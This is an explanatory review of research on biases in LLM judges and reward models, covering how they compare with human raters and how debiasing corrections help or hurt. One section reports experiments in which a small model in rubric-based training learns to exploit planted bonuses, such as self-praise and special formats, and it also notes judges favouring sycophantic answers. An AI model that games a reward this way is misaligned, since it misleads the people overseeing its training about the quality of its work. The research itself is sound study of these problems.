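Before calling an effect a fault, an experimenter needs a standard for how much the feature ought to count. If a judge adds 0.8 points when an answer contains a list, that isn't necessarily a bias, because readers like lists too. A preference for long answers may also be reasonable, since an answer may be long because it covers more of the question. The standard can come from human choices or from known correctness.

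### Human choices or known correctness

Most judges and reward models stand in for people, so it makes sense to compare them with people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that developers who want a judge to agree with people should correct it relative to human preferences. They model the judge's underlying score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

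The human score measures how much people value the answer, including any value they place on the feature itself, and γ is how far the judge departs from people in scoring that feature. For example, if β is 1 and a list adds 0.5 points to the human score and 0.8 to the judge's, γ is 0.3. A developer who removes the judge's whole preference for lists would make it score them 0.5 points too low, a larger error than the original 0.3. The right correction is 0.3, but finding it requires human verdicts on the same answers.

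People are an imperfect standard because they can prefer a fluent false answer to a plain true one, have prejudices, and disagree with one another. Judging answers by known correctness avoids these problems. When Weon and Kang's reward model ranked commented broken code above uncommented working code, that was a mistake, however much readers like comments. But correctness can only be used for tasks with checkable answers, and it can't rank two answers that are both right. If both programs pass their tests, the tests can't show whether the comments deserve any points. A sensible compromise is to use correctness when one answer is more correct than the other, and human choices when they are equally correct.

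### Five features measured against people

In the fullest study of this kind, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) chose five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o (2024) write the answers, and used RATE's double rewriting to make the counterfactual pairs.

They matched the questions to the features. The questions for sycophancy include an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so that there is something to agree with. The questions for vagueness are about research on language technology, where a reader clearly wants specifics.

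Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. Let Δ be the model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Then, over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ I(Δ > 0)

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |I(Δ > 0) − H|

I(Δ > 0) is 1 when the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and H is the same for the human majority. Skew is therefore how often the model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from people's. (Elsewhere in statistics, miscalibration means that stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies.)

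A model can have the same skew as the human majority but high miscalibration. For example, if each picks the longer answer in half the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews match and miscalibration is 100%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models from 2024, all trained on the same collection of preferences: two Skywork-Reward models (Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two smaller GRM models. On average, the models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Structure would have looked like the worst of the five biases if there had been no human votes to compare against.

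The reward models were far more tolerant of jargon than people were. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which on its own looks like indifference, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed, exceeded 50%. Unrelated choices with these skews would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on individual pairs did not help predict people's.

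The reward models also chose the longer answer more often than people did (60.1% vs. 33.7%), and their miscalibration on vagueness was above 50%. They chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of these pairs.

The AI judges had different faults. GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) picked the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about 50%. The judges were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness.

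The human votes are less reliable than they appear from these figures. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The actual scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The majority verdict on any one of those pairs was therefore close to chance, and even a model with perfectly typical human tastes would often disagree with it. People's overall skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs.

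Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters for vagueness were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were studying. The appendix also has the instruction for removing sycophancy where the instruction for removing structure should be. If GPT-4o actually received that instruction, the structure pairs may differ in unintended ways.

### From the training data to a correction

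Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the reward models' training examples. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, that answer was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model could learn such imbalances as rules.

On the counterfactual pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so people leaned slightly against features that the models favoured. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, which ignores this difference in sign.

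This fits the idea that the models exaggerated patterns in their training data, but doesn't prove it. All four learned from the same collection, so there is no model trained on balanced data to compare them with.

To correct the models, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model further on these pairs, in which the answer with the feature is always the rejected one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

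Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 17 and 23 points. Only these two changes were statistically distinguishable from zero. Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The rises may be noise, but they are what one would expect from a method that always teaches the model to dislike the feature. People liked structured answers as much as the reward models did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

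### How people and models weigh the same features

Some researchers have given the same factorial experiment to people and to models, so that their whole sets of weights can be compared. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested how much different errors count. They wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed one character in each to create an error in a person's gender or age, or in the colour or type of their clothing. Twenty-five students rated the descriptions from 0 to 100, shown next to either the photograph or a correct description. The table gives the average ratings for descriptions shown with the photograph, calculated from the study's fitted model. A low rating means a severe error.

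| Error | People | GPT-4o (2024) | Doubao 1.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People considered a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o treated the two about equally. When a correct description replaced the photograph, people became about 6 points more lenient towards colour and clothing errors and hardly changed on the other two kinds of error, while GPT-4o became roughly 30 points more lenient towards all four. GPT-4o's change was mostly in overall severity, which would cancel out when two descriptions are compared, but for people the relative weights of the errors changed.

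A correlation can hide such differences. Ratings by DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), which saw only text, had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of the text-only trials. Yet the model rated colour errors and age errors about the same, while people rated them 12 points apart.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the brain's special processing of colour. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and each rating for an error type rests on only eight photographs. The human ranking also differs between studies. In a 2020 study, people judged colour errors the most severe, followed by gender, clothing type and age. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to testing people in a laboratory and to hiding the correct description when the photograph was visible.

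Human choices are a worse standard when the feature is a person's social group. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four factorial surveys, in which respondents rate descriptions of invented people, much like the freelancers in the hiring grid. About 500 people took each survey. Eleven open models from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families (2024 and 2025) rated each description 400 times. The researchers grouped these ratings by description so that the repeats didn't inflate the sample.

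People and models matched most closely in the hiring survey, where both favoured candidates with a degree. In another survey, respondents played a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points below men, while the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B rated them 0.15 and 0.05 points above men, respectively. Here a judge that matched people exactly would reproduce their prejudice. A developer who wants equal treatment needs a different standard, an effect of zero, and Mistral's +0.15 also departs from that.

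Weeber and colleagues think that explicitly mentioning a group triggers responses the models learned in later training, when developers taught them not to react negatively to such groups. They support this with their finding that the same models still tended to choose stereotyped answers on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. But the base version of Mistral-7B, which had no such training, rated trans women 0.17 points above men, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The result is still a useful warning for audits of AI judges, because a feature may have a different effect when it is stated than when it is only implied.

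### Why the judge's verdicts can't settle it

Human labels are expensive, so developers often try to remove a bias using only the judge's own comparisons. They add length to a Bradley–Terry model and subtract its estimated effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that the comparisons can't reveal how much to subtract. The model is

log-odds of choosing a over b = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

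Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bonus for wordiness, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Adding any number δ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted verdict the same, because the two changes cancel. An invented example has one wordy answer and one terse answer, and ignores position.

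| Invented explanation | Quality of wordy answer | Quality of terse answer | Bonus for wordiness | Wordy answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wordy answer is better | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| The answers are equally good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| The wordy answer is worse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 73% |

The preference for the wordy answer is legitimate in the first row and a fault in the other two, but all three rows predict the same verdicts. The experimenter can still estimate the position bias by presenting the same two answers in both orders.

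Collecting more comparisons doesn't help estimate c. The researchers collected verdicts from four open judges on 48 sets of answers, the largest with 6,320 comparisons. In every set, moving c up or down by as much as a point and refitting the qualities left the fit unchanged to four decimal places.

Software will nonetheless report a value for c, because the usual Bayesian version of the model starts by assuming that quality and wordiness are unrelated. It then counts any association between winning and wordiness as bias and shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero. In simulations, the correction helped when quality and wordiness were unrelated, but did harm once their correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

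Correcting for length and formatting helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. In the Neighbor subset of LLMBar, the worse answer is superficially attractive, and people marked the longer answer as better in only 13% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini (2024) chose the longer answer in 40%. The correction raised its agreement with people from 0.58 to 0.86. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the better answer was longer about half the time, agreement changed only from 0.94 to 0.93. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave higher scores to longer summaries, so the correction removed credit for real quality. The share of the best summaries that the method identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

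The two results are less directly comparable than they look, because the LLMBar correction used human labels to set how much less weight to give length, while the SummEval correction had to rely on the assumption. A developer without labels therefore shouldn't expect to match the 0.86 achieved with them.

Counterfactual pairs, such as a terse and a wordy version of the same content, remove the ambiguity in the model. If the rewrite leaves quality θ unchanged, comparing the two versions measures the bonus for wordiness, c, directly. The comparison doesn't show whether readers value the extra words, so the experimenter still needs an outside standard to call the bonus excessive.

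A cheaper safeguard is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. In tests on 60 sets of answers, this check blocked every harmful correction with ten verdicts, but it allowed only 34% of the corrections that would have helped. With 40 verdicts, it allowed 59% of them.

### Which effects training exploits

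Developers worry about biases in reward models largely because a model in training may learn to exploit them. A large measured effect seems the obvious warning sign, but it may not be a good predictor. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting biases of known size. In this kind of training, an AI judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Their reward was

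reward = task score + α × b

Qwen3.5-27B (2026) gave each answer its task score. In a separate role, it also checked each answer for one planted feature and set b to 1 if the feature was there and 0 if not. The features were specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B (2025) on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with one planted feature per run and α at 0.5.

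A perfect conjoint study of this reward would find the same weight for every planted feature, but the features behaved very differently in training. The table shows the training step at which exploitation of each feature began. The researchers defined this as the step by which the gap between the reward and the task score had widened and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
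|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health, specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

In the other two runs, blessings on the instruction task and format on the health task, the model never exploited the bonus.

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany success during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.5 means the odds of finding the feature were half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Features with low ratios took longest to become common. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with good answers when the two occur together, and discourages it when they don't.

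Rarity is another possible explanation. Training can only reinforce what the model already produces sometimes, and the researchers suggest that the two features that did not become more common were rare in those tasks.

Once exploitation had begun, how fast a feature spread seemed to depend on how hard it was to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the specific words every time, the blessings 99% of the time and the self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. The format also spread much more slowly than the rest in training. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the share of answers with the format took about 140 steps each time to rise from 20% to 30%. A larger bonus made exploitation start sooner but didn't speed up its spread. This conclusion is tentative because it rests mainly on one feature in one task, and on one small model.

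Self-praise started late but did the most harm to the skills the model was supposed to learn. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. It scored 27.3 after training with either the bonus for specific words or the bonus for format.

To predict exploitation, an auditor should therefore measure more than the judge. It would help to know how often the model in training already produces the feature, whether the feature tends to accompany good answers, and how reliably the model can produce it on request.

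### Corrections inside reward models

A developer who has decided that an effect is a fault can also correct the reward model without retraining it. Shinoda and colleagues compared three ways to do this. The simplest subtracts 0.001 points per character of the answer. Another estimates how the score rises with length across many answers and subtracts the whole trend, which amounts to assuming that length carries no information about quality.

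The third is their own method. They looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five surface features (length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap with the wording of the question) and fixed each at its median value. This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs. (The unchanged model's scores differ slightly from those RM-Bench published.)

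| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length trend removed | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neurons fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Removing the length trend raised Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 29. Judging by the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, the corrected model favours plain answers about half as strongly as the unchanged model favoured elaborate ones. Fixing the neurons avoided the loss on Easy pairs but barely changed the bias on FsfairX. On a smaller reward model, GRM-gemma2-2B (2024), fixing the neurons raised Hard accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 0.5.

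Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected versions of FsfairX to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). They then had gpt-4-turbo (2023) judge the trained model's answers against gpt-4-turbo's own. Fixing the neurons raised the trained model's win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the penalty per character lowered it to 46.9%. When the win rate was adjusted for length, the penalty did best at 44.0%, compared with 39.5% for the neuron method and 37.8% for no correction. The penalty had shortened the answers by about a fifth. Whether it helped depends on how much of gpt-4-turbo's preference for longer answers is legitimate, which these win rates can't measure.

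Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of a reward model, where it multiplies its internal representation of an answer, h, by a set of weights, w, to get the score. For each of seven features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, they find a direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. The new weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

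Setting λ to 1 removes the effect of moving along C on the score, and smaller values remove part of it. Each feature has its own λ, chosen so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount. For each new set of answers, the method selects the features that most influence the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred.

Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on pairs from a public voting site. In every pair in the last set, people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. An overcorrected reward model would do well on that set and on the Hard pairs, as FsfairX did after losing its length trend. Accuracy on Easy pairs would show whether these models were also overcorrected, but the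 main results don't include it.

Liu and colleagues trained two small models with RM-Mistral-7B (2024) as the reward model, before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) rated the trained models' answers for quality from 1 to 10.

| Model and reward | Quality | Sycophancy | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
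| Qwen3-4B, edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both models wordier and more sycophantic. With the edited one, sycophancy fell below its starting level and most or all of the extra length disappeared, with no meaningful loss of quality. However, all the quality ratings come from one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and if it prefers shorter responses, its ratings would overstate the quality of the edited version.
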